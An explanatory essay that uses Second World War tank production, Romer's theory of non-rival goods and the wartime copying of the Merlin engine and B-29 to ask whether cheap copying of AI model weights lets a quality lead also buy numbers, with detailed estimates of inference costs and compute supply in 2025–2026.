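# How near-free copying of AI models changes the tradeoff between quality and quantity

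## The tank comparison and the argument from copying

When better equipment costs more per unit, a buyer with a fixed budget faces a tradeoff between quality and quantity, and must choose between a few good units and a larger number of worse ones. Militaries have faced this tradeoff with ships and aircraft, but the usual example is the tanks of the Second World War. Artificial intelligence (AI) seems to escape it. A better AI system is expensive to develop, but its owner can then duplicate it for little more than the price of copying a file, which suggests that the side with the better system can also have the larger numbers. How far this is true depends on other factors too, including computer chips and what rivals can obtain.

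### Tigers and Shermans

The Tiger I was a German heavy tank of about 55 tonnes, with 100 mm of frontal armour and an 88 mm gun. The M4 Sherman, the standard American medium tank, weighed a little over half as much, and its original 75 mm gun could not pierce the Tiger's front at any range. Henschel built 1,347 Tiger Is between August 1942 and August 1944. Ten American manufacturers built 49,234 Shermans between February 1942 and July 1945, about 37 for every Tiger I.

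The German advantage in quality was real. *Swinging the Sledgehammer* (Wilbeck, 2002), a thesis for the US Army's staff college, reports that the German heavy tank battalions destroyed about 8,600 enemy tanks and lost 1,580 Tigers (Tiger I and Tiger II combined). That is 5.4 enemy tanks for each Tiger lost, or about 12 if only Tigers lost in action are counted. These ratios are probably too high, since Wilbeck had few Soviet records to check the German claims against.

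The cost of a Tiger is much less certain. The German army's procurement price was 290,375 reichsmarks, but a crew manual of August 1943 listed 800,000 reichsmarks and 300,000 hours of labour. American Heritage (2025) repeats the figure for hours. The historian Bruce Newsome regards the manual's numbers as propaganda meant to make crews use the tank efficiently. A common figure for the Sherman is 48,000 hours, so the Tiger took about six times as much labour if the manual was right, but the true ratio is quite possibly much lower.

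A US Army price catalogue of 9 August 1945, which Spoelstra reproduces on a hobbyist website, lists the Sherman at $44,556 to $64,455, depending on the version. The army used these accounting prices for transfers to allies and for declaring surplus property, and they leave out much of the cost of starting production. Spoelstra's page also divides total American spending on tanks of all types by the number built and gets about $68,000 each, which includes early spending on the large tank factories at Detroit and Grand Blanc. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* describes a large federal programme of investment in plant and equipment, spending that a tank's catalogue price may not include.

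Comparing the two prices requires an exchange rate, and the available one is doubtful enough to nearly invalidate the comparison. Panzerworld's *Product Prices*, a hobbyist's compilation, values one reichsmark at 40 to 50 US cents. At that rate, a Tiger's procurement price was $116,000 to $145,000, or the price of 1.8 to 3.3 Shermans. Using the crew manual's price instead, a Tiger equals five to nine Shermans. The two enemies had no open currency market to test the rate, and Panzerworld's *Currency Exchange Rates* records that German forces fixed rates in occupied countries to increase their own purchasing power.

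Prices also changed during the war. Harrison (1989), in *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937-1944*, found that Soviet munitions prices fell so fast that an official index, apparently based on spending, grossly understated the change in real output. A German wartime price and an American price from August 1945 may differ for a similar reason. Prices can also fail to reflect shortages. Porsche's competing design for the Tiger lost largely because its troubled petrol-electric transmission needed a lot of copper, which Germany could not spare.

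Comparing tanks priced in the same currency is safer. The German army could have bought about 2.8 Panzer IVs, its own medium tank, for the price of one Tiger.

The Sherman has the better reputation for reliability. American Heritage calls it supremely reliable and connects this with the need to ship it across oceans, while The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Sherman Tank* describes it as simple to build and easy to maintain. The Tiger's reputation for breaking down is only partly fair. In returns from May 1944 to March 1945, an average of 65% of Tigers were fit for action in the west and 70% in the east, close to the Panzer IV's 71% and 68%. But keeping them fit took a lot of work. *Fire and Fury* (Moore, 2022), a dissertation on the Tiger battalions, reports that one battalion needed four maintenance companies, while a typical tank regiment needed two. Replacing a single inner road wheel could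 mean removing eleven others. One battalion used about 50 kg of spare parts per Tiger per day in the summer of 1943.

This mattered a great deal when the army retreated. Enemy action accounted for 45% of the 1,580 lost Tigers in Wilbeck's count. Crews destroyed another 41% themselves, often because a Tiger had broken down or run out of fuel and nobody could tow it away.

In *Why the Allies Won*, Richard Overy gives much of the credit for the Allied victory to the mass production of a few standard designs, alongside leadership and morale. Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction*, puts more weight on how little steel, fuel and labour Germany had.

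Unit cost was one of several causes of the Tiger's fate. Moore puts its average fuel use at 550 litres per 100 km and its fuel capacity at 540 litres. The German railways had to acquire 270 special wagons to carry it. Henschel assembled it in one factory, which had no room to expand and made it easy for Allied bombers to interrupt supply. Even the highest cost ratio above, nine to one, is far below the ratio of 37 to one in numbers built. Much of the remaining gap came from a difference in industrial resources. Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, estimates that at its peak American industry made almost as many munitions as all its allies and enemies together. Germany also put most of its tank production into other models.

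### The tradeoff as a formula

Call the quality of a unit q, the cost of one unit of that quality c(q), and the budget B. The number of units a force can have is then

N = B / c(q)

The tradeoff exists whenever c(q) rises with q, because a fixed budget then buys fewer units. If the better unit costs twice as much, N falls by half.

A budget of 100 million reichsmarks would buy 344 Tigers at 290,375 reichsmarks each, or 964 Panzer IVs at about 103,700 each (the Tiger's price divided by 2.8). On price alone, the Tigers are the better purchase only if each one is worth more than 2.8 Panzer IVs.

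A country short of steel or skilled welders can measure its budget B in those instead of money, and this may change the best balance between quality and quantity. c(q) also includes running costs, since a tank that needs twice the fuel and mechanics costs more to keep in the field, whatever its purchase price.

The function c(q) leaves out the cost of the design. Germany paid to develop the Tiger once, and any number of factories could have worked from the same drawings. But each further Tiger still needed its own steel, gun and engine, so building the tanks cost more than designing them. An AI model is expensive to develop, but each further copy is nearly free.

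### What a copy of an AI model is

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question or a page of code, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A large model has billions of weights, sometimes trillions, stored in a file like any other data.

To train a model, the developer starts with more or less random weights, runs the model on an enormous quantity of text and other material, and uses a procedure that adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of AI chips for weeks or months. (An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications at the same time, with fast memory beside it for the weights.) The computation used to produce a model is its training compute, and the developer pays for it once.

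Using the finished model is called inference. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word letter is about 400 tokens. The model computes one token at a time, adding each to the text before computing the next. The work the chips do for every token is called inference compute, and its total grows with each task, while the compute used for training does not.

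A copy of a model is, strictly, a duplicate of its weights file, which does nothing while it sits on a disk. Once a set of chips has loaded the file, the chips can run many streams of work from that one copy, drafting a contract in one and looking for errors in a program in another. Each running stream is an instance. People who imagine "a million copies" of a model at work usually mean a million instances, which might need far fewer than a million duplicates of the file. An instance corresponds to a tank in the field, and its running cost is the price of the inference compute it needs.

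### The argument in six premises

A developer or a country has a quality lead when its model does more than a rival's best, or does the same things more reliably. With tanks, a lead of this kind had to be paid for in numbers. The argument from copying is that with AI it brings numbers with it. Six premises carry the argument:

1. Copying a better model costs almost nothing. The developer has already paid for the training, and duplicating a good model's file is about as cheap as duplicating a bad one's.

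2. There is hardware to run the copies. The owner has the chips, and the electricity to power them, for as many instances as the argument calls for.

3. The better model does not cost proportionately more to run. If it needed ten times the computation for each task, the same chips would finish a tenth as many tasks, and c(q) would climb with quality much as it did for tanks.

4. The work of many copies adds up. A thousand instances have to achieve far more than one does, which they would not if they all gave the same answer or made the same mistake.

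5. The leader can keep rivals from the same model. Copying is just as cheap for a rival who has obtained the weights, and in that case both sides have the numbers and neither has the lead.

6. The rest of the economy or army can use the output. Someone has to run the experiments that the instances propose, or install the software repairs they write.

Conclusion: a quality lead converts into numbers.

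When copying is cheap, c(q) no longer includes the price of the duplicate, only the cost of running an instance. If that cost stays level as q rises, N no longer falls. N is still limited by B, which now goes mostly to chips and power. The claim is that the owner can spend all of B on the best model available and give up little or no quantity.

The difference is clearest when a better design arrives. An army that has 964 Panzer IVs when its engineers finish designing the Tiger still has 964 Panzer IVs, and it must build every Tiger from new steel. If the premises hold, a company running 10,000 instances of last year's model can load the weights of a better, newly trained model onto the same chips and have about 10,000 instances of it, perhaps within the day.

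## Why a design can be shared without being used up

A company that loads its model's weights onto a second set of chips still has them on the first. Economists call such a good non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without leaving less for others. The standard account of non-rival goods comes from Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). Romer had industrial designs in mind, and his reasoning applies to the drawings of a tank as well as to a weights file. The fact that a design is free to reuse therefore cannot by itself explain how AI differs from tanks.

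### Non-rival, excludable and free

Romer sorts goods by two properties, one of which is whether they are rival. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents anyone else's, as with a tank, which can be in only one battle at a time. According to *Paul Romer* (2019), a review of his work by the economist Charles Jones, one of Romer's favourite examples of a non-rival good is oral rehydration therapy, a recipe of water, sugar and a few cheap minerals that keeps children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Using the recipe doesn't use it up, though the minerals can run out.

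A good is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. Romer's example is a computer program's code, which is non-rival, but its owner can encrypt it and the law can forbid others to copy it. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on the law. A parking space at a shopping centre is rival but hard to exclude anyone from, because guarding it would cost more than it is worth.

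Economists call a good public if it is both non-rival and non-excludable, like the results of basic scientific research. Romer places most technology between public and ordinary private goods, because it is non-rival but partly excludable, for example through patents or trade secrets. The same is true of a model's weights while the developer keeps them on its own servers, though theft or publication would end the exclusion.

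Non-rivalry is different from zero marginal cost, which means that supplying one more unit costs nothing. The design of a disk drive is non-rival, so a firm can reuse it for the next drive at no charge, but the firm must still pay for that drive's metal and wages. A spreadsheet program has a marginal cost close to zero because the product is a set of instructions, and copying it takes almost no material. A publisher may still charge a good deal for a copy that cost it almost nothing if it can exclude people who do not pay.

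### The replication argument

In Jones's version of Romer's main argument, a firm that wants to double its output of computers can build an identical factory across the street, with equivalent workers and materials. It does not have to invent the computer again, because both factories can use the same instructions.

Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte hard disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer writes 2 trillion megabytes, apparently meaning bytes, but this does not affect the ratios.) A second such factory and another 100 workers double yearly output to 4 million megabytes, with no further engineering.

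Now suppose the firm had put 20,000 hours into the design and got a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. With two factories and 200 workers, it would produce 200,000 drives a year, or 6 million megabytes. Doubling every input, including the design work, would triple its output.

In symbols, let X stand for all the rival inputs (the factory, workers and materials), A for the knowledge in the design, and F(A, X) for the output. For any multiple λ greater than 1,

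F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X)

The first line describes the second factory across the street. The second line follows from the first as long as a better design is worth anything. Romer made up the 50% improvement in the drive, but the second line would hold even at 1%. Economists call this property increasing returns, and it also applies to money spent on training a model.

If the firm sells its drives at marginal cost, the revenue covers only the workers' wages and the interest on the factory, leaving nothing for the 10,000 hours of engineering. The firm has to charge more than marginal cost, which it can do only if it can keep competitors from using the design freely. Jones credits an early version of this problem to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that information ought to be free, since another use of it costs nothing, but that nobody would then have a reason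 to produce it. An AI developer that has paid for a training run faces the same problem, so it has a commercial reason to keep its weights from rivals.

Romer also assumed that a constant research effort would keep knowledge growing at a constant rate. Jones cites evidence against this, including a typical estimate that research productivity falls by about 5% a year. But the replication argument does not need that assumption, only a design that two factories can use at once.

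It also describes what would happen if a firm could double its rival inputs. Romer notes that doubling them may be impossible in practice, and that the proof does not depend on whether a firm can do it. In a war, though, being unable to double those inputs can be the whole problem.

### The Merlin goes to Detroit

The Rolls-Royce Merlin was the V-12 engine that powered the Spitfire and the Hurricane. In the summer of 1940, Britain wanted American factories to build it too and was willing to share the design. *Packard Builds the Rolls-Royce Merlin* (McCutcheon, 2026), compiled from US Army records, shows that the first two candidates thought little of the offer.

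In May 1940, Chrysler staff examined a Merlin engine at Wright Field, the Army's aviation test centre in Ohio. The company's president then wrote to the Treasury that designing a new engine would be quicker than producing this one. Ford estimated that 3,000 engines would cost $43.5 million, plus about $23 million for tools, though an Army colonel reported that Ford's figures were pure guesses. Ford then refused to build engines for the British, and the plan collapsed. On 24 June the president of Packard, a Detroit carmaker, said his company was willing to build the engine.

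Packard began by redrawing the whole engine, because Rolls-Royce used first-angle projection, a drafting convention that puts the views of a part in the opposite places from the third-angle projection Packard used. Packard decided to mark the prints it already had as unfit for production. It also planned to replace some of the British screw threads with American ones, but gave this up so that parts would fit engines built in either country. The drafting went on through the winter, according to the label on a photograph in the Detroit Public Library, *Men working at drafting tables for production of Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX*.

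The drawings also left things out. On 29 July Packard's head of engineering, Jesse Vincent, strongly recommended starting with mica-insulated spark plugs, which he thought American firms could supply. Less than three weeks later he forwarded a report by J. E. Ellor, one of several Rolls-Royce engineers who had come from England. Ellor had found that mica plugs worked well for no more than ten hours in the more powerful Merlins. Ellor and a colleague could also tell Packard about a two-piece cylinder block that Rolls-Royce had tested for over 2,000 hours but had not put into production, because it did not want to disrupt its factories in wartime. Packard had no production to disrupt, so it started with the newer block. *Packard-Built Merlins* (1943), an account in the British trade magazine Aircraft Production, confirms that resident engineers from the Rolls-Royce works at Derby collaborated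 with Packard from the outset.

Even with this help, Packard had not finished an engine by March 1941. The Army blamed a shortage of machine tools and gauges. It also listed other possible causes of delay, including incorrect and outdated drawings, the need to build up an organisation, and frequent design changes from Britain, with 900 in February alone (McCutcheon reproduces the list). By 21 May the first Packard-built Merlin had run for about six and a half minutes before its supercharger vanes began to rub and Packard shut it down.

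Packard began production on 2 August 1941, according to the label on another of the library's photographs, *Packard engineers checking a Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX engine*. That was a little over 13 months after it had agreed to take the work. The library's notes give the time from blueprint to production as forty weeks, which must leave out the early months. Production also started slowly. The Army's list of engines under test, dated 1 August, has five on it. In March the Army had not expected peak output, 40 engines a day, until August 1942. Packard needed more than a million square feet of factory space for the work. Three new factories provided 553,171 square feet, according to the library's *Plan for Packard factory to build Rolls-Royce Merlin XX engines*, and its existing plants provided the rest.

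### The bomber without drawings

The Soviet Union copied a much larger machine, the American B-29, without its maker's consent. The B-29 was the most advanced heavy bomber of the Second World War, and developing and producing it cost about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb project. The United States ignored a Soviet request for 120 of them. But in July 1944, American crews in trouble over Japanese-held territory began diverting to the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet Union acquired four B-29s, one of them wrecked.

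In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. According to *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009), by the aviation historian Walter Boyne, Tupolev's team took one aircraft apart, kept another intact for reference and flew a third. They measured, photographed and weighed every piece, and analysed its material. An account that the blogger Bayou Renaissance Man quotes in *A compelling story from aviation history* (2014) says the work involved about 105,000 parts and 40,000 detailed drawings, made by a thousand draftsmen.

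Soviet engineers copying the B-29 could measure a part without learning how to make it. Soviet mills rolled aluminium sheet in metric thicknesses and could not convert to American ones, so for each aluminium part the engineers had to work out whether the next size up or down would be strong enough. They still kept the aircraft within 1% of its planned weight. Plastics, radar and the computers that aimed the guns were harder to copy, since Soviet industry had made little or nothing like them. The engine was easier, because Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years and already had a suitable engine related to the B-29's. Hundreds of factories took part, and thousands of workers had to learn new skills.

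The first copy, the Tu-4, left the factory on 28 February 1947, 20 months after Stalin's order, and flew on 19 May. More than 270 were in service by 1950, and CBS News' *Piece By Piece* gives the eventual total as 850. According to Boyne, the Soviet Union spent more on this bomber than on any earlier aviation project, although Boeing had already done the design.

Packard had the drawings, sample engines and advice from the people who had developed the Merlin, while Tupolev worked from three intact aircraft and a wreck, with the help of the secret police. An engine and a bomber are too different for the gap between 13 and 20 months to show how much time the drawings and advice saved. Both projects also spent some of that time building and equipping factories, which any new product would have needed. Both had government backing during or just after a war, and both succeeded. Copying projects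 with less support may well have taken longer or failed.

Still, neither copy used up the original. Rolls-Royce went on building Merlins at Derby, and the Soviet near-copy of the B-29 did not make the American planes fly any worse. The designs were already non-rival, as were those of the Tiger and the Sherman. Packard and Tupolev lacked machine tools, trained workers, suitable metal, and the knowledge of how to make the design work. The first three are rival inputs, part of Romer's X, but the knowledge is harder to classify.

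### Know-how in a file

Romer contrasts a design with the ability to add. Both are knowledge, but the ability to add exists only in a particular person, who can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Much of what skilled people know is like this, and they could not write down a good part of it. Knowledge that people cannot write down is usually called tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi described by saying that people know more than they can tell.

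The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs argue that AI changes this. In the model of Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, tacit knowledge is what makes experts scarce. Workers attempt problems and take the ones they cannot solve to an expert. If a worker can solve a share z of the problems alone, and each request for help takes a share h of the expert's working time, then the number of workers one expert can support, n, satisfies

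h × n × (1 − z) = 1

Suppose workers solve half their problems themselves and each request takes a tenth of the expert's time. The expert can then support 20 workers. To support 40, the firm needs a second expert, who also had to be trained from scratch.

With AI, adding a second expert takes another unit of compute. A trained model's weights store what it has learned from examples, including patterns that nobody could state as rules. Ide and Talamàs describe this knowledge as codifiable to machines but not to humans. An engineer can copy the weights perfectly without understanding the expertise in them, and the copy will work just as well. Packard had to redraw the Merlin engine and bring in Ellor, whereas a second data centre with the same chips and software can use the weights as they are.

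Ide and Talamàs point out that all knowledge, tacit or written, is in principle non-rival, but that using it always takes something rival, either a person's time and effort or a machine's computation. In their model, each AI agent occupies one unit of compute, and the supply of compute is fixed. They assume that this supply is large compared with human time, citing the long growth of computing power and the speed of current models. This assumption includes much of what the second premise of the argument from copying asserts, so their model cannot be evidence for that premise. They also give every firm access to the same AI, so no firm has a quality lead.

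### Is this just software?

A sceptic could reply that none of this is new. Romer listed software among the non-rival goods in 1990. His example of an ability tied to a human body was adding, which cheap calculators had already been doing for years. Software companies have always been able to write a better program once and ship it to every customer. If that never abolished the tradeoff between quality and quantity in the rest of the economy, it is not obvious why a new kind of program should.

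The sceptic is right about copying, because the replication argument applies equally to a spreadsheet and a weights file. In one respect the spreadsheet is the better example, since running it takes so little computation that its marginal cost is close to zero, while a large model needs expensive chips for every task.

Ide and Talamàs distinguish AI from ordinary business software by which abilities someone can put into the file. Ordinary software automates mental work that people can reduce to explicit procedures. A programmer can automate addition, for example, because people know its rules and can write them out. Much office work is harder to reduce to rules. One of their examples is the payments company Klarna, which used OpenAI's models to automate the work of more than 700 customer-service agents. If Ide and Talamàs are right, the economics of software stays the same but now applies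 to a much larger share of the work people do for a living.

A copy of a spreadsheet also needs someone to use it. A firm with ten accountants gains little from ten thousand copies, so human time limits the useful number long before the cost of copying does. Ide and Talamàs make a similar distinction between AI that can only advise a person and autonomous AI that can do the work itself. Both kinds are equally easy to copy, but only autonomous AI can keep adding workers after the firm has run out of people to advise, and total output in their model is higher with it. They wrote in 2025 that most applications fell somewhere between the two. The argument from copying depends on autonomous AI, because the number of useful instances is otherwise limited by the number of people available to operate them.

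There is also reason to doubt how much tacit knowledge models acquire, since language models learn largely from text, which contains only what people managed to write down. A model could learn from Ellor's experience with spark plugs because he put it in a report, but a machinist's feel for a badly fitting part is much less likely to be in the training data. Ide and Talamàs leave manual work of that kind to what they call physical AI, meaning robots that run on AI models, and in 2025 they wrote that its automation might come later. With today's models, Packard could have had as many advisers on its ignition system as it wanted by the autumn of 1940, but it would still have been waiting for machine tools in March.

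## What it costs to copy a model and what it costs to run one

Packard's imaginary ignition advisers would have needed chips to run on but no further training. How many the company could have had also depends on what it counted as one adviser. The word "copy" can mean a weights file, a running instance, or a worker-equivalent, which is the amount of running AI that gets through as much work as one person. On the same hardware, the number of copies can differ by a factor of tens of thousands depending on which meaning is used.

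### Copying the file

Kimi K2.6 is a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights, so anyone can check the file's size. It has about a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, or half a byte, they fill 500 gigabytes. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second can move that in

(500 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits) ÷ (10 × 10⁹ bits per second) = 400 seconds

or a little under seven minutes.

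Copying the file to many machines takes surprisingly little extra time. Suppose a developer wants it on 48,000 machines, and every machine that has it passes it to one that doesn't. The number of machines with the file then doubles every 400 seconds, so 16 rounds are enough, which takes under two hours if every link runs at full speed. A file ten times as large would take most of a day, still far less than the weeks or months of training. The argument from copying is therefore right in its first premise, that copying a better model costs almost nothing.

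### One rack at work

Running the file is much harder than copying it. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, contains a detailed calculation for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips from Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia's AI chips. The rack can do up to 720 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, and its 13.4 terabytes of fast memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second to the processors. In the basic case, each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer.

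In the first stage, called prefill, the chips process all 8,000 tokens of the prompt together and cache intermediate results for each token so that they don't have to compute them again later. This takes about 1 millisecond of computation per user. The chips also have to fetch the weights from memory, which takes 0.9 milliseconds however many users there are.

Writing the answer, called decoding, is a different kind of job. The chips produce the tokens one at a time and fetch the weights again for each one. For a thousand tokens that adds up to 868 milliseconds, plus about half a millisecond per user for fetching the cache. There is little arithmetic to do in the meantime, and the processors mostly wait for memory. (Kimi K2.6 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token, but different tokens need different ones. With hundreds of users, the rack ends up fetching nearly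 the whole file.)

The remedy is batching, which means serving many users at once. The rack fetches the weights once and uses them for everybody's next token. Operators can also overlap the two stages, so that the processors read new prompts while the memory is busy with other users' answers. The time for a batch of B users is then whichever of these is longer:

computation: 1.5 × B milliseconds

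moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

| Users at once | Time per batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,740 | 2.6 s | 667,000 | 380 |

The first row is too pessimistic, since a rack with one user does not need to fetch every weight, but the pattern holds. Going from 100 users to 870 multiplies the rack's output by six and slows each user by less than a third. Within the rack, the weights are non-rival in Romer's sense, because one fetch serves every user. At about 870 users the processors have no spare time, so any further user takes computation away from the others and the rack's total output does not rise.

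When prompts are long, batching stops helping at a much smaller number of users. The model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so this part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the limit is about 130 users.

Operators can also use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one fetch of the weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI puts the gain in total output at 1.6 to 2 times, but only while memory is the bottleneck.

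With all this included, the rack's theoretical output is a little over 600,000 tokens a second, but real racks produce less. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model, and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These losses lower the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second. The test runs were on a much smaller scale than a full rack, so the corrected number is partly an extrapolation.

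The number of instances a set of chips can run depends on how fast each one needs to be. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed that users accept. At that speed, the rack could serve about 11,400 people at once from a single copy of the weights. At 350 tokens a second, it could serve a tenth as many.

### All the Blackwell chips together

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough of these chips to fill about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the more powerful GB300 racks. The chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. The last figure is the important one for AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps and may have to process a large amount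 of code at once.

Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the number of tokens that Google and the whole industry process. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple every year.

The demand figure is the weaker of the two, because a count of tokens mixes those from small, cheap models with those from large ones, and prices changed over the same period. There was also spare capacity to begin with. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell chips alone could serve every token then being processed worldwide, about 5 billion a second, if prompts were short or medium-length. With very long prompts, the chips would have difficulty meeting the potential demand from programmers alone, which could be anywhere from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

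Supply may also be growing faster than the May estimate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a finding that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The newer measure accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which matter more for long prompts, but 4.6 is still less than half of 10.

A September 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year. This is partly because smaller models catch up with what larger ones used to do. The trend helps customers who are content with last year's quality, but the best model available may be no cheaper to run than its predecessor was.

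### Counting workers

Most estimates of how many AIs a company could run come from one division:

number of instances = compute available ÷ inference compute per instance

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4. Davidson supposed that OpenAI would take the chips that had trained the model and use them to run it. Training took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, so the chips managed

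3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (115 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

Davidson put GPT-4 at about 500 billion weights. Each weight costs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, which makes 10¹² operations per token. The chips could therefore write 3 million tokens a second. Giving each copy 10 tokens a second, a rough human pace, makes 300,000 copies. (With 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure that also circulates for GPT-4's training, the answer is 200,000.)

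The division accounts only for the limit on computation. As the rack shows, chips generating answers spend much of their time waiting for data from memory unless hundreds of users share them, so the real number could well have been lower.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a larger number in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei wrote that the resources used to train a powerful future model could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and that this matched the cluster sizes expected by about 2027. That would equal tens or hundreds of millions of human workers, if an instance working at 10 times human speed counts as 10 workers. Amodei did not explain the estimate in as much detail as Davidson did.

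*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) underlies the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI research becomes automated within a few years. It considers a model of 10 trillion weights running on 1,000 inference chips of a type that did not yet exist. If the owner fits as many streams of work into memory as possible, the chips run 440,000 instances at 45 tokens a second each, for a total of about 20 million tokens a second. If the owner instead spreads each copy of the model over ten chips to gain speed, they run 1,000 instances at 1,350 tokens a second each, and total output falls by more than nine-tenths, to 1.35 million tokens a second.

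Dean forecast that the leading AI company would use 6% of its compute to run 300,000 instances at 230 tokens a second in early 2027, rising to 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end of that year. At Davidson's rate of 10 tokens a second per worker, this is equivalent to 7 million workers, rising to 26 million. The forecast's summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human speed, which implies more than twice the output in its detailed table. The late-2027 figure also depends on the model shrinking from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion while becoming far more capable, which is an assumption of the scenario and not an observed trend.

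These calculations don't establish how much output is equivalent to one worker's. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, written in late 2025, compared several estimates for OpenAI, whose models were producing an estimated 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which makes OpenAI's output equivalent to 80 million people. But a model's tokens may not be worth as much as a person's. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that took people an hour, and by that standard the same output was equivalent to only 2.4 million to 24 million people. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by a guess at the human brain's, gave about 100,000.

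Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks that the models could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

The same definitions can be applied to the world's Blackwell chips. They produce very different workforces from the same hardware:

| Output that counts as one worker | Workers, 128,000-token prompts | Workers, 8,000-token prompts |
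|---|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens a day (thinking speed, eight hours) | 180 million | 7.2 billion |
| 10 tokens a second, day and night | 50 million | 2 billion |
| 800,000 tokens a day (software tasks, low estimate) | 54 million | 2.2 billion |
| 8 million tokens a day (software tasks, high estimate) | 5 million | 216 million |

On Davidson's definition, the chips could run 50 million to 2 billion workers using about 48,000 copies of the weights, one per rack. Changing the definition changes the result by a factor of 33, and changing the prompt length changes it by a factor of 40. The top right-hand figure is close to the population of the Earth, which is a reason to doubt thinking speed as a standard. For software work, the bottom figure in the left-hand column is probably the most realistic, because such work involves long prompts and many tokens per task. A model that reasons for longer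 before it answers uses even more tokens. The software figures come from GPT-5, and Kimi K2.6 might need more or fewer tokens.

A forecast of "millions of AI workers" therefore means little unless the forecaster says how many tokens each worker uses and how long the prompts are.

The seven-minute file transfer happens once, but each extra worker costs money to run every day. Moonshot charges $4 per million tokens that Kimi K2.6 writes. An instance writing 10 tokens a second all day produces 864,000 tokens, which cost about $3.50, plus a charge for reading the prompts. By the high estimate for software tasks, one worker-equivalent uses 8 million tokens a day and costs $32. Both costs are far below a programmer's wage, but a million such workers would cost $3.5 million or $32 million a day, depending on the estimate.

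### Shortage and surplus in 2026

No single company can use all of the world's chips. OpenAI had around 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the total between them, and they had to divide it between research, training and inference. Much of the rest ran other things, such as social media recommendation systems. A developer with the best model can try to rent more chips, but by May 2026 the hourly price of renting one had risen by about 30% that year. Epoch AI thought the most likely cause was buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had agreed to rent an entire data centre from a competitor, xAI, along with part of another, for up to $15 billion a year.

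Google is a clear example of a company with a good model and too few chips. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than anyone else. Yet around March 2026 it told Meta that it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted to buy for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The Financial Times reported this in June, and The Express Tribune carried the Reuters summary as *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026). The shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal projects, and Meta encouraged its staff to use tokens more efficiently. Several other Google customers also got less capacity than they wanted but were affected less.

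Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, explains that Meta had used Gemini to help remove harmful content and scams because it worked better than Meta's own Llama models. Meta had begun moving this work to Muse Spark, a newer model of its own. Google could not supply as much Gemini access as Meta wanted, which gave Meta one more reason to use something else despite Gemini's lead in quality over Llama.

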